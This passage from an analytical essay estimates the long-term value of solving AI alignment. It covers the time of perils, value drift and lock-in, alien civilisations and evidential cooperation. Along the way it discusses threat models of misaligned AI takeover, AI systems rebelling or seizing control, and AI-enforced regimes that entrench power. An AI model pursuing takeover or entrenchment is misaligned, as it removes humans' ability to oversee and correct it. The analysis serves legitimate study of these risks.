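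Bradley and Saad don't claim ethical alignment is impossible. They recommend delaying such systems until people have resolved these problems, and they don't think developers should create unaligned ones instead. The harm during training would be tiny compared with the value of billions of galaxies, so it hardly changes p(A − U). Causing that harm could still be seriously wrong, and it would affect the long run if people kept treating mass-produced digital minds the same way.

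Protecting AI systems could also make people safer. MacAskill notes that a well-treated AI has less reason to rebel, although giving AI systems too many rights too early could make it easier for them to take control.

### Bringing powerful AI closer

Research that makes AI do what people want also makes it easier to sell. Christiano worked from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they would rate highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT. In the discussion of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that ChatGPT had led to the equivalent of $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities.

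Christiano replied that simpler methods worked nearly as well and that others would eventually have developed RLHF. He argued that safety researchers usually account for little of the progress in capabilities, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up. One participant guessed that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived only one to four weeks later.

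Such research does more harm than good if the lost time adds more risk than the research removes. Suppose each month of preparation lowers the chance of takeover by half a percentage point. Research that brings powerful AI forward by two weeks would then have to lower that chance by more than about 0.23 points to reduce the risk overall. The half-point figure is only illustrative, and estimates depend heavily on the kind of work that remains.

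Soares thinks losing time is very harmful because some research can't be rushed. In his toy model in *A note about differential technological development*, alignment needs 25 years of work in which each step depends on the last, plus 900 years of work that many people can share. If powerful AI is 26 years away, completing all the shared work doesn't help if doing so brings AI two years closer, because 24 years is too short for the 25 years of sequential work. The model assumes that an incomplete solution is worthless, which makes the harm from lost time look extreme. If powerful AI is only a couple of years away, as Benton thinks it may be, a problem that needs 25 years would remain unsolved with or without the acceleration, unless AI speeds up the research or governments impose a long pause.

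Alignment research can also speed up deployment by removing reasons for caution. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of an AI with safety problems they understand, but may overlook more obscure ones. Solving the obvious problems then leads to an earlier release, leaving less time to solve the rest. He recommends drawing attention to the obscure problems instead.

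One commenter doubted that leaders would hold back even for obvious problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety, which makes Dai's premise more plausible. But if safety problems are what slow training, a partial fix could end the slowdown too soon. Work on obvious problems may also teach researchers what they need to solve the obscure ones. Dai attributes this argument to Christiano.

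### Complete solutions and partial progress

Near misses are a risk of partial progress on alignment. An AI with reversed values isn't aligned, and a superintelligence sincerely trying to create happy minds would probably check what people meant by happiness before filling the universe with such minds. Early deployment is also mainly a risk of partial progress, because it doesn't make takeover by misaligned AI more likely once every developer uses a working solution. It would still leave people less time to guard against takeover by humans.

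Solving alignment completely wouldn't prevent a takeover by humans, gradual disempowerment or the entrenchment of present attitudes, because all three can happen when AI does what its users want. People can also mistreat AI systems while working toward a complete or partial solution. Someone could therefore think that a complete solution would be very good but that some partial progress would be worse than none.

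## How large is the future at stake, and how long would the gain last?

The gain from solving alignment, p(A − U), is a share of the value of the best feasible future. To compare it with the benefits of something like curing malaria, we have to multiply it by that value, which depends on how many lives such a future could contain and how long it could last. The gain also has to last, because if people kept control of AI but lost everything to some other disaster a few centuries later, solving alignment would have saved only those centuries.

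### Counting future lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives are lost for each century humanity delays settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate that counted only biological humans, with ten billion around each star. The loss was still more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

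Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years uses up only 1% of a billion-year future, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause in AI development would use up about one part in 100 million of such a future, so it would be good for the long run if it lowered the chance of a worthless future by more than that.

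Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living and that their value adds up, so one person's happiness counts the same no matter how many other people are happy or when that person lives. He thinks his conclusion still holds even if only a significant part of what matters adds up in this way. It doesn't hold on views that put a low upper limit on value, because a thousand times as many people might then make the future hardly any better.

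In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates how many people will live in the future, averaged over the ways the future might go. If people stay on Earth, he expects about 11 billion lives per century for a million years, or over 100 trillion lives in total. That is about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. He then considers settlement beyond Earth, and digital people who each run on about 20 watts, as a human brain does.

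| How far people spread | Typical duration | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 2.5 billion years | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 2.5 trillion years | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | 2.5 trillion years | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

These numbers are very rough. Newberry says he calculated the Milky Way's population by multiplying the Solar System's population by the number of stars, but that gives a result about 100,000 times higher than his. His overall estimate of 10³⁰ lives also looks too low for someone who takes all these scenarios seriously, because even a one-in-a-million chance of 10⁴⁵ lives adds 10³⁹ to the average.

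The total is still enormous on much more sceptical assumptions. Newberry considers someone who thinks that people will never leave the Solar System, that they have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of filling it, and that they will use almost none of their resources for digital people. He reports 10²⁸ lives on these assumptions, although the inputs multiply to about 10²³. Even the lower figure is a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

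The Doomsday Argument suggests that such totals are too high. If 10²³ people will ever live, we are among the first trillionth of them, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Newberry replies that this reasoning is disputed. One rival principle treats your own existence as evidence that many people will live, which exactly cancels the argument. He adds that the argument gives at most a starting estimate, which evidence about physics and technology can change.

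The right multiplier for p(A − U) is the size of the best feasible future. An expected number of lives like Newberry's already allows for the chance that people die out early or never leave Earth, and so does A, so multiplying by it would count that chance twice. If the best feasible future held only 10¹⁴ good lives and value were proportional to their number, a gain of 0.02 would be worth two trillion lives, or about 250 times the present population. With 10²⁷ lives, it would be worth 2 × 10²⁵.

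### Thorstad's objection

Newberry gets a figure of 100 trillion future lives on Earth by assuming that humanity will last about as long as a typical mammal species. But many people who worry about AI think the risk of existential catastrophe this century is around 20%. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, and there would be about 44 billion future lives.

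Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses this point to argue that high risk can make reducing risk less valuable. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and let r be the chance of extinction in any century. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the future is worth

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 0.2, the future is worth 4v. With r at 0.001, it is worth 999v.

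Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Halving the larger risk prevents ten times as many catastrophes, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long. Removing this century's risk completely would add only v, the value of one century. Reducing the risk by one percentage point adds 0.01v/r, which is smaller when r is high.

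The gain is larger if later centuries are better or more populous, but high risk still limits it. If a century's value grows with the square of time, the tenth century from now is worth 100v, where v is the value of the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v if risk is 20% per century, and about 50,000v if it is 0.2%.

A solution to alignment could also protect later centuries. Suppose that misaligned takeover, which would be as bad as extinction in Thorstad's model, makes up half of a constant 20% risk per century. Removing it permanently would lower the risk to 10% and more than double the value of the future, from 4v to 9v. Other dangers would still limit the future to nine centuries on average.

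This problem is hard to see on the 0-to-1 scale because 1 represents the best feasible future, which is also shorter when risk stays high. If we knew that risk would stay at 20% per century, the best feasible future, which only one future in 10,000 beats, would last about 41 centuries. The future's expected length would be four centuries, about a tenth of that. Someone could therefore agree with MacAskill that the future is worth about 0.1 while thinking that the amount at stake is tiny.

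### A time of perils

Thorstad's result changes if risk is high now but will soon fall. Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils". Suppose that the risk is r this century and a much lower l in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth v + v(1 − l)/l, which equals v/l, so the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

f·r·v/l.

With f = 0.1, r = 0.2, l = 0.001 and v = 1, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.001 = 20. If risk stayed at 20% after this century, the same action would be worth 0.1. When risk instead falls to l, doubling r doubles the gain, so pessimism about this century makes the action more valuable.

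The dangerous period also has to be short. The table shows the gain from the same action, in units of v, when risk stays at 20% for several centuries before falling.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
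| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this far. He thinks it would not fall enough even if humanity became wiser, more patient or more united, as some writers hope. For example, a world government would have only 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's people has now. He thinks this is unlikely to make anyone more than 20 times as concerned about extinction.

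Another argument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that societies spend more on safety as they get richer. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for a time of perils. But he points out that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but countries tend to leave global problems to one another.

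Settling other planets would help protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

The most important argument for alignment is that AI itself might end the dangerous period. He sets this argument aside because it raises too many questions for a single paper.

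### Would aligned superintelligence make the future safe?

If every developer used a working solution, takeover by misaligned AI would stop being a danger. Aligned AI could also help with other dangers by detecting new diseases early, finding flaws in weapons systems and helping rival countries make agreements they can trust. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if people could reliably read an AI system's goals, two countries could each build all their military AI to obey a treaty and check that the other had done the same.

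The number of dangerous inventions may also be limited. If AI speeds up research enough, people might discover nearly everything within decades, after which no new technology would upset the balance between attack and defence. The dangerous period would then be short but intense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people would have to deal with such challenges much faster than their institutions are designed to, with little time for trial and error.

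Space settlement could provide more protection than Thorstad allows if AI makes it possible sooner than he expects. He accepts that a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster approaching from another star, but he thinks such a civilisation is many millennia away. MacAskill thinks settlement could start within years or decades. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to every other reachable galaxy. The journeys would still take a long time, but people would no longer depend on one planet.

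Aligned AI might create as many dangers as it removes. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives people, including the power to build dangerous technologies more easily. An AI that obeys its user doesn't reduce that danger if the user wants a weapon. If attacking with engineered diseases turns out to be much easier than defending against them, the only protection might be constant surveillance, which people might refuse to accept. Rival states with perfectly aligned AI could still go to war.

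Later risk would have to be extremely low for the future to reach the sizes that Bostrom and Newberry describe. At a risk of one in a thousand per century, humanity would last 100,000 years on average. To last a billion years on average, it would need a risk of about one in ten million per century. Physics may allow a risk that low. Newberry reports a probability of at most one in ten million per century for the natural disaster that would be hardest to escape, a collapse of the vacuum of space, which would destroy everything it reached. But careful management alone is unlikely to keep the risk from human causes that low for so long, so war and misuse would have to become almost impossible.

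Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report by the think tank Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that someone might need in order to argue that AI safety work is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI would end the time of perils. Six concern present risk, such as whether some misaligned AI will seek power. Five concern what aligned AI would do:

- It can solve other existential risks.
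- It also prevents misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Bad actors never control it.
- No unknown danger remains.

Five more premises concern whether the future will be large and good, and the last two are the moral claims that value adds up across lives and that future lives count nearly as much as present ones. Bernard doesn't estimate the probability of each premise. As an illustration, he calculates that if all 18 are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%.

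These percentages are probably much too low. Bernard warns that multiplying many probabilities like this can mislead, that some premises may be unnecessary, and that many are correlated. For instance, an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics can probably also stop people from building misaligned AI. Including the premises about AI takeover would also count them twice for someone who has already estimated p. Even if the five premises about what aligned AI would do are independent, the probability that all five are true is 3% if each is 50% likely and 24% if each is 75% likely.

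Even a small chance that later risk will be low makes cutting risk now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 3% chance that risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, and that otherwise it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.03 × 20v + 0.97 × 0.1v, or about 0.7v, which is seven times the gain without that chance. If risk would fall to one in ten million instead, the gain would be about 6,000v. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest for people who are nearly certain that later risk will stay high. For others, the result depends on small chances of very long futures, and some people object to basing decisions on such chances.

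### Gains that fade

Solving alignment might also make less difference over time even if civilisation survives. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney considers efforts to put the world into a better state and keep it there. The benefit ends if a later event undoes that state, or would have brought it about anyway. He calls these "exogenous nullifying events".

In his main example, someone spends $1 million to help humanity survive the next thousand years. A later war that kills everyone would nullify the benefit. So would the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth, or the arrival of aliens, if humans would otherwise have been extinct by then.

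Let δ be the increase in the chance of survival and λ the rate of nullifying events per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−λt). The expected value of the effort is

δ × ∫ V(t) e^(−λt) dt,

where V(t) is the difference per year, at time t, between a world with a civilisation and one without. If V is constant and the future is long enough, this comes to δV/λ. It has the same form as f·r·v/l, except that λ also includes events that would have brought about the better state anyway.

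Tarsney compares two versions. In one, people stay on Earth and V is constant. In the other, they start settling the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach then grows roughly with the cube of time, and so does V. Exponential decay eventually outweighs this growth, but the growth can add enormous value first.

He chooses his other numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that a thousand years of work on survival by all of humanity would raise the chance of success by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, which makes δ about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes only 300 million people per star, living about as well as happy people do today. The table compares the value of spending $1 million this way with the value of spending it on health programmes in poor countries, which he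 expects would provide 10,000 years of healthy life.

| Chance of a nullifying event per year | If people settle space | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle space, the effort to reduce risk is better when the chance of a nullifying event is below about 1 in 7,400 per year, or 1.3% per century. If they stay on Earth, the chance must be below about 1 in 83 million per year. Less cautious assumptions raise this second limit to 0.6% per year, if $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion and the Solar System supports a hundred times as much value as Earth does today.

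Nobody knows the true rate, so Tarsney recommends averaging over the possible rates instead of choosing one. If there is a 1% chance that people settle space and the rate is one in a million, that possibility alone makes reducing risk about 470,000 times as valuable as the health programmes. He concludes that longtermism mostly survives the objection, although its advantage may come from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

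Tarsney finds that if humanity settles space and events that would end the gain occur at a rate of one per 100,000 years, 99% of the value comes within about the first million years, so the gain doesn't have to last for billions of years.

The gain from solving alignment is the difference between a future that people control and one that misaligned AI controls. That gain would end if people later lost control anyway, or if the AI's civilisation would eventually have become as good as theirs. The second possibility seems less likely than recovery after human extinction. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. But an AI that had taken over would probably already control the planet and could stop a rival from emerging. How long the gain lasts therefore depends mainly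 on whether people would stay in control.

### Would values drift?

People might keep control and still lose what they cared about. Each generation has somewhat different values from the last, and over longer periods evolution has changed species beyond recognition. If this continues, our distant descendants, whether humans or AI systems, may want things that seem worthless to us. Solving alignment would then only have delayed an astronomical loss.

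How long the gain from solving alignment lasts depends on how fast human values change. Suppose each century brings a 1% chance that changing values make the human future no better than the one a misaligned AI would have created. The gain then lasts about 100 centuries on average. In a billion-year future, it would be worth one part in 100,000 of a permanent gain. The share would be even smaller if people settled space, because most of the resources would become available only after the gain had ended.

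But drift in human values cancels the gain only if both futures end up about equally good. Human values could change a great deal and still lead to a better future than a misaligned AI's values would. Change can also be an improvement. People in the eighteenth century might have seen the end of slavery as drift, but most of us are glad it happened. Change that comes from evidence and argument may bring people closer to what they would want on reflection. The serious danger is that some values will become common because they help their holders spread, whether or not those values are good.

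Aligned AI might also be able to stop such change. If it controlled most of the world's computers and weapons and kept the goals people gave it, shifts in human culture would not alter how it used distant galaxies. But the drift argument might apply to AI systems too, since they could also vary and compete, and the most expansionist would then tend to win. The drift argument therefore depends on whether anyone can stop competition and copying errors from changing the goals of powerful AI systems.

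### The case for lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly. They think institutions built from such AI could pursue those values for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

MacAskill describes how this could work if one country or alliance dominated the world. Its leaders would write a constitution and build an AI whose goal was to enforce it. They would put that AI in charge of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working AI systems learned and changed, the original could be restarted to check that they still followed the constitution. He compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander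 Hamilton to settle disputes about what the United States Constitution means.

Many of the usual causes of political change might also disappear. Rulers now die and are replaced by people who want different things, but a digital ruler would not have to die and could fill the army and government with copies of itself. Rulers could also design new citizens to approve of the regime, so a dictatorship might last without spying on anyone. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

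A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines one that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects people to attempt something like it, since rulers have often tried to preserve their power, and staying in power usually helps people protect whatever they value.

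This makes lock-in possible, but not certain. Governments that expected to last forever have tended to fall, although none of them had AI. Lock-in would also require alignment techniques that keep working as AI systems learn, which may be harder than aligning a single system once. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds that even a regime that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is still more than enough time for the comparison with helping people today.

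MacAskill expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in the future's value, which measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. He attributes most of that reduction to things other than extinction and AI takeover, such as who holds power and how people divide up space. In his view, much would remain undecided in 2100 even if people solved alignment.

Even a modest chance of lock-in makes the expected gain long-lasting. Suppose a human-controlled future has a 10% chance of keeping its advantage over a misaligned AI's future for a billion years, and a 90% chance of losing it to drift after 10,000 years. The advantage then lasts about 100 million years on average, and almost all of that average comes from the futures with lock-in.

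The values of A and U therefore matter far more in futures with lock-in than in futures where nothing stays fixed. Lock-in could preserve a good constitution, but also a dictatorship or a moral mistake. If p is 0.2, U is zero, and A is 0.1 on average but only 0.05 in futures with lock-in, the lasting gain from solving alignment is 0.01 rather than 0.02.

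## Do other civilisations in the universe change the estimate?

People who score human extinction as zero usually assume that the galaxies humans could have reached would otherwise stay empty. If another civilisation would settle those galaxies, extinction loses less value than that score implies. The loss from a misaligned AI takeover doesn't shrink in the same way, because the AI would probably settle those galaxies first.

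Suppose people would end up with 100 galaxies, and aliens would eventually settle 60 of them if nobody from Earth did. People and aliens would each achieve half of a galaxy's possible value, and a misaligned AI would achieve none. The 100 galaxies are then worth 50 under human control, 30 after human extinction and 0 after an AI takeover. Extinction therefore reduces their value by 20 and takeover reduces it by 50, whereas without aliens each would reduce it by 50.

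If the chance of takeover is 20%, solving alignment is worth 10 in these units whether or not the aliens exist. If they do exist, the gain on the 0-to-1 scale rises from 0.10 to 0.14, because A falls from 0.5 to 0.29 while U falls from 0 to −0.43. But that scale now covers a smaller range, because the best feasible future is only 70 units better than extinction, down from 100.

A takeover can be worse than extinction even if the AI creates something of value. With Greenblatt's figures of two thirds for human control and one ninth for AI control, takeover is worse if aliens would otherwise settle more than a sixth of the galaxies and use them as well as people would.

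### Would anyone else use the same galaxies?

If no intelligent life from Earth settled our corner of the universe, the odds that aliens would are "perhaps about even", according to MacAskill and Trammell in Forethought's *Supplement* to the *Better Futures* essays. Another species on Earth might also replace us, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen is more doubtful about that. In an online debate (*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett, 2025), he said it was reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces a technological culture like ours.

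Maxime Riché gave a higher estimate in a 2025 series of forum posts. His first hypothesis is that other civilisations would claim most of the resources we would have used. His best guess is that they would claim at least 84% of them, based on simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022. A more conservative model that Lukas Finnveden published in 2019 gives 64%.

Both figures depend on a view about how to make decisions. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their actions cause, while under evidential decision theory they should also consider what their actions are evidence for. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us, our choice is evidence about what they choose, since they reason exactly as we do. Riché's estimates include the effects of all those choices.

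Counting every copy of our civilisation gives more weight to crowded universes. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In the first, civilisations are rare, and a vast region contains one copy of us, whose galaxies nobody else would take if it went extinct. In the second, the same region contains 20 copies. Each would get a quarter as many galaxies as the single copy in the first scenario, and others would take all of those galaxies if it went extinct. Someone who counts only their own civilisation's galaxies gives the crowded scenario a quarter of the weight of the empty one, so others would recover 20% of the galaxies it would expect to lose by going extinct. Someone who counts every copy's galaxies gives the crowded scenario five times the weight of the empty one, which raises the share recovered to 83%.

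Without copies, Riché thinks the recovered share is probably below 50% on Cook's simulations and below 1% on Finnveden's model. He suggests that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should mostly follow the evidential one, because much more is at stake under it. He admits this argument isn't fully rigorous, and it has the same weakness as averaging moral views, since the theory with the higher stakes dominates.

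### Would they use the galaxies as well as we would?

Riché's second hypothesis is that other civilisations would create about as much value from the same resources as ours would. He guesses 95% to 99% as much but is very unsure. His 80% confidence interval runs from a quarter as much to twice as much.

He assumes that we are typical unless we have evidence otherwise. He thinks no such evidence moves the estimate far, because we know so little about how a species' origins affect what its descendants do over billions of years. He also expects similar pressures to shape all civilisations that reach other stars. Their ancestors probably had to dominate their planet, cooperate in large groups and outcompete rivals in technology and wealth.

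Other researchers expect bigger differences. Soares guessed that a future run by humans would be better by a large factor than one run by a random alien species. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* also argues that settlement by aliens or another species from Earth may be worse in expectation than settlement by our descendants. Aliens shaped by similar pressures could share our ability to cooperate but not our idea of a good life. But if people would mostly fail to agree on what is valuable, as MacAskill fears, human control would have less of an advantage over alien control.

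In Tremlett's symposium, the AI researcher Tyler John objected that we can steer our own future but have no control over what aliens do. Riché replied that his hypothesis compares the average value of our future and theirs, not how much we can change either. Aliens can presumably try to steer their futures too, so our ability to steer ours doesn't set us apart from them. It is still a reason to improve the human future, which Riché recommends.

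MacAskill asked which value we should assign to aliens' futures if people could raise or lower the value of their own by working on it. He thought we should compare our prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilisation, and that we might reasonably conclude ours are much better or worse. Riché answered that this matters little while our influence on the far future is very uncertain. It would matter more to someone choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI.

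John also asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting another civilisation take over. Riché said it wouldn't, because an alien civilisation has some chance of aligning its own AI with good values, whereas with a misaligned AI, alignment has already failed.

### Four kinds of work compared

Riché combines his two hypotheses by multiplying 84% by a cautious 90%, which gives about 75%. On this estimate, if humanity never settled space, other civilisations would create about three quarters of the value that ours would have created on average.

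He uses this figure to compare four idealised kinds of work:

- *Preventing extinction:* reducing risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.
- *Containing misaligned AI:* making AI less likely to spread through space if it turns out to be misaligned. He calls this "Plan B".
- *Improving alignment:* making a civilisation from Earth more likely to be aligned, without changing the chance that there is one.
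- *Doing both:* dividing effort equally between improving alignment and making it more likely that Earth produces a spacefaring civilisation at all. Riché thinks current AI safety work is closest to this.

Let s be the chance that Earth produces a spacefaring civilisation, a the chance that it is aligned if so, and C the value that others would create without it. An aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0, so the expected value is

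s × a + (1 − s) × C.

A small increase in s adds a − C per unit of probability. Turning a misaligned civilisation into an aligned one adds 1, and keeping a misaligned one out of space adds C. Riché assumes that probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to change. Alignment has a 50% chance of success in his optimistic scenario and a 1% chance in his pessimistic one. In both, a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of spreading through space.

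| Kind of work | Optimistic, others recover nothing | Optimistic, others recover 75% | Pessimistic, others recover nothing | Pessimistic, others recover 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Containing misaligned AI | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Improving alignment | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Doing both | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Including other civilisations in the estimate reduces the value of preventing extinction by three quarters but doesn't change the value of improving alignment. Containing misaligned AI, which has no value without other civilisations, becomes about half as valuable as improving alignment in the optimistic scenario and a fifth as valuable in the pessimistic one.

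The case for containment also depends on whether it can work. Riché suggests training early AI systems not to want to settle space, then removing that preference if they turn out to be aligned. But if training failed to give an AI the intended goals, it might also have failed to give it this preference. The case is weaker still if the AI's own civilisation would have some value.

Riché also speculates that some safety work could do harm. An early misaligned AI might be able to destroy humanity but be too weak to survive afterwards, which would leave the galaxies to other civilisations. Controlling that AI could give a stronger misaligned AI time to take over and spread. He thinks this effect is unlikely to make such work harmful overall, and the argument leaves out the people the early AI would kill.

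### MacAskill and Trammell's adjustment

MacAskill and Trammell ask how aliens affect Flourishing (F), the expected value of the future if people avoid near-total loss this century. Let f* be the value of the best feasible future and f the expected value of the future, both before considering aliens. If we didn't exist, aliens would use, on average, a share A′ of the resources we would have used.

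They assume that we and the aliens would divide any contested resources equally, that both would put them to equally good use on average, and that twice the resources create twice the value. Forethought gives the result as

F = (f − fA′/2) / (f* − fA′/2).

If f* is 1, f is 0.1 and A′ is 0.5, F is 0.075/0.975, or about 0.077. Without aliens it would be 0.1.

This formula subtracts what aliens lose to us but not what we lose to them. On the stated assumptions, we would keep only 1 − A′/2 of the resources. The region would be worth f on average with us in it and fA′ without us, so our existence adds f(1 − A′). In the best feasible future it adds f*(1 − A′/2) − fA′/2. Dividing the first by the second gives

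F = f(1 − A′) / [f*(1 − A′/2) − fA′/2].

The table compares the two formulas, with f* at 1.

| A′ | Published formula, f = 0.1 | Corrected, f = 0.1 | Published formula, f = 2/3 | Corrected, f = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.91 | 0.057 | 0.018 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The third row corresponds to Riché's 84%, which is a share of what we would hold after competing with other civilisations. In the last row, aliens would use everything just as well without us, so our existence makes no difference on average. In both formulas, aliens lower F, but the correction matters a lot when A′ is high.

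MacAskill and Trammell point out that a takeover by an AI with worthless goals would now have very negative value, because it would take resources from aliens. To keep the value of such a takeover at zero, they suggest setting the zero point there instead of at extinction. They say aliens still lower F on this definition, but on their three assumptions aliens don't affect F. Our expected contribution becomes f(1 − A′/2) and our best feasible contribution f*(1 − A′/2), so F is again f/f*.

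Under the same assumptions, if a misaligned AI would take the same share of resources as we would, aliens reduce the value of preventing a takeover by the fraction A′/2 and the value of preventing extinction by the fraction A′. If A′ is 0.5, the value of preventing a takeover falls by a quarter and the value of preventing extinction falls by half.

### Civilisations we will never meet

Some civilisations may be so far away that nothing we do could ever affect them. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues that we might still have reason to cooperate with them. The idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is to treat your choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere do. Promoting their values would then be evidence that they are promoting yours. The argument applies only to people who care what happens in places they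 can never reach.

Suppose you can create either 1 unit of value by your own standards or 3 units by the standards of some distant agents, who are as numerous as the distant agents who share your values. If your choice is equally strong evidence about what each group will do, helping the agents with other values is worthwhile, because they provide 3 units by your standards for each unit that you and those like you give up. If your choice is less than a third as strong as evidence about the agents with other values, helping them loses more value by your standards than it gains.

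In *Implications of ECL* (2023), Finnveden concludes that ECL makes preventing extinction slightly less important, because aliens would settle some of the space we left and we would have reason to care about their values. He estimates that aliens could never reach about a third of the space we could get to first, and he would be surprised if ECL gave random alien values more than half the weight of our own. If aliens settled the other two thirds and their values had half the weight of ours, extinction would still lose two thirds as much value as it would in an empty universe.

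ECL might also make preventing an AI takeover slightly less important, because a misaligned AI would pursue values that some distant AIs share. Finnveden thinks this effect is unlikely to halve the value of alignment work. Distant AIs probably differ more from us in their minds and situations than evolved aliens do, so our choices are weaker evidence about theirs. Many AIs may also not care about distant places, or may not accept this kind of reasoning.

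Finnveden sees a stronger case for influencing how a misaligned AI would treat other civilisations. ECL could make such work about 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* describes one option, which is to avoid giving AI systems spiteful values or an unwillingness to compromise. Trying to give a misaligned AI goals that distant misaligned AIs would approve of is much harder to assess, and he can't tell which changes would do more good than harm.

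Finnveden would leave most other questions for later, because future people will know more about what other civilisations might value and will be the ones deciding how to use the galaxies. He makes an exception for irreversible mistakes, such as an early AI making unwise commitments to distant agents.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that the idea should affect what people do now. He argues that agents' choices may be much more closely linked to the choices of agents who share their values than to those of other agents. Finnveden takes this possibility seriously, and estimates that his choices give at least 10% as much evidence about what people with different values will choose as about what people who share his values will choose. At exactly 10%, helping people with different values would have to create more than ten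 times as much value by their standards as you lose by yours.

### Trade or conflict at a distance

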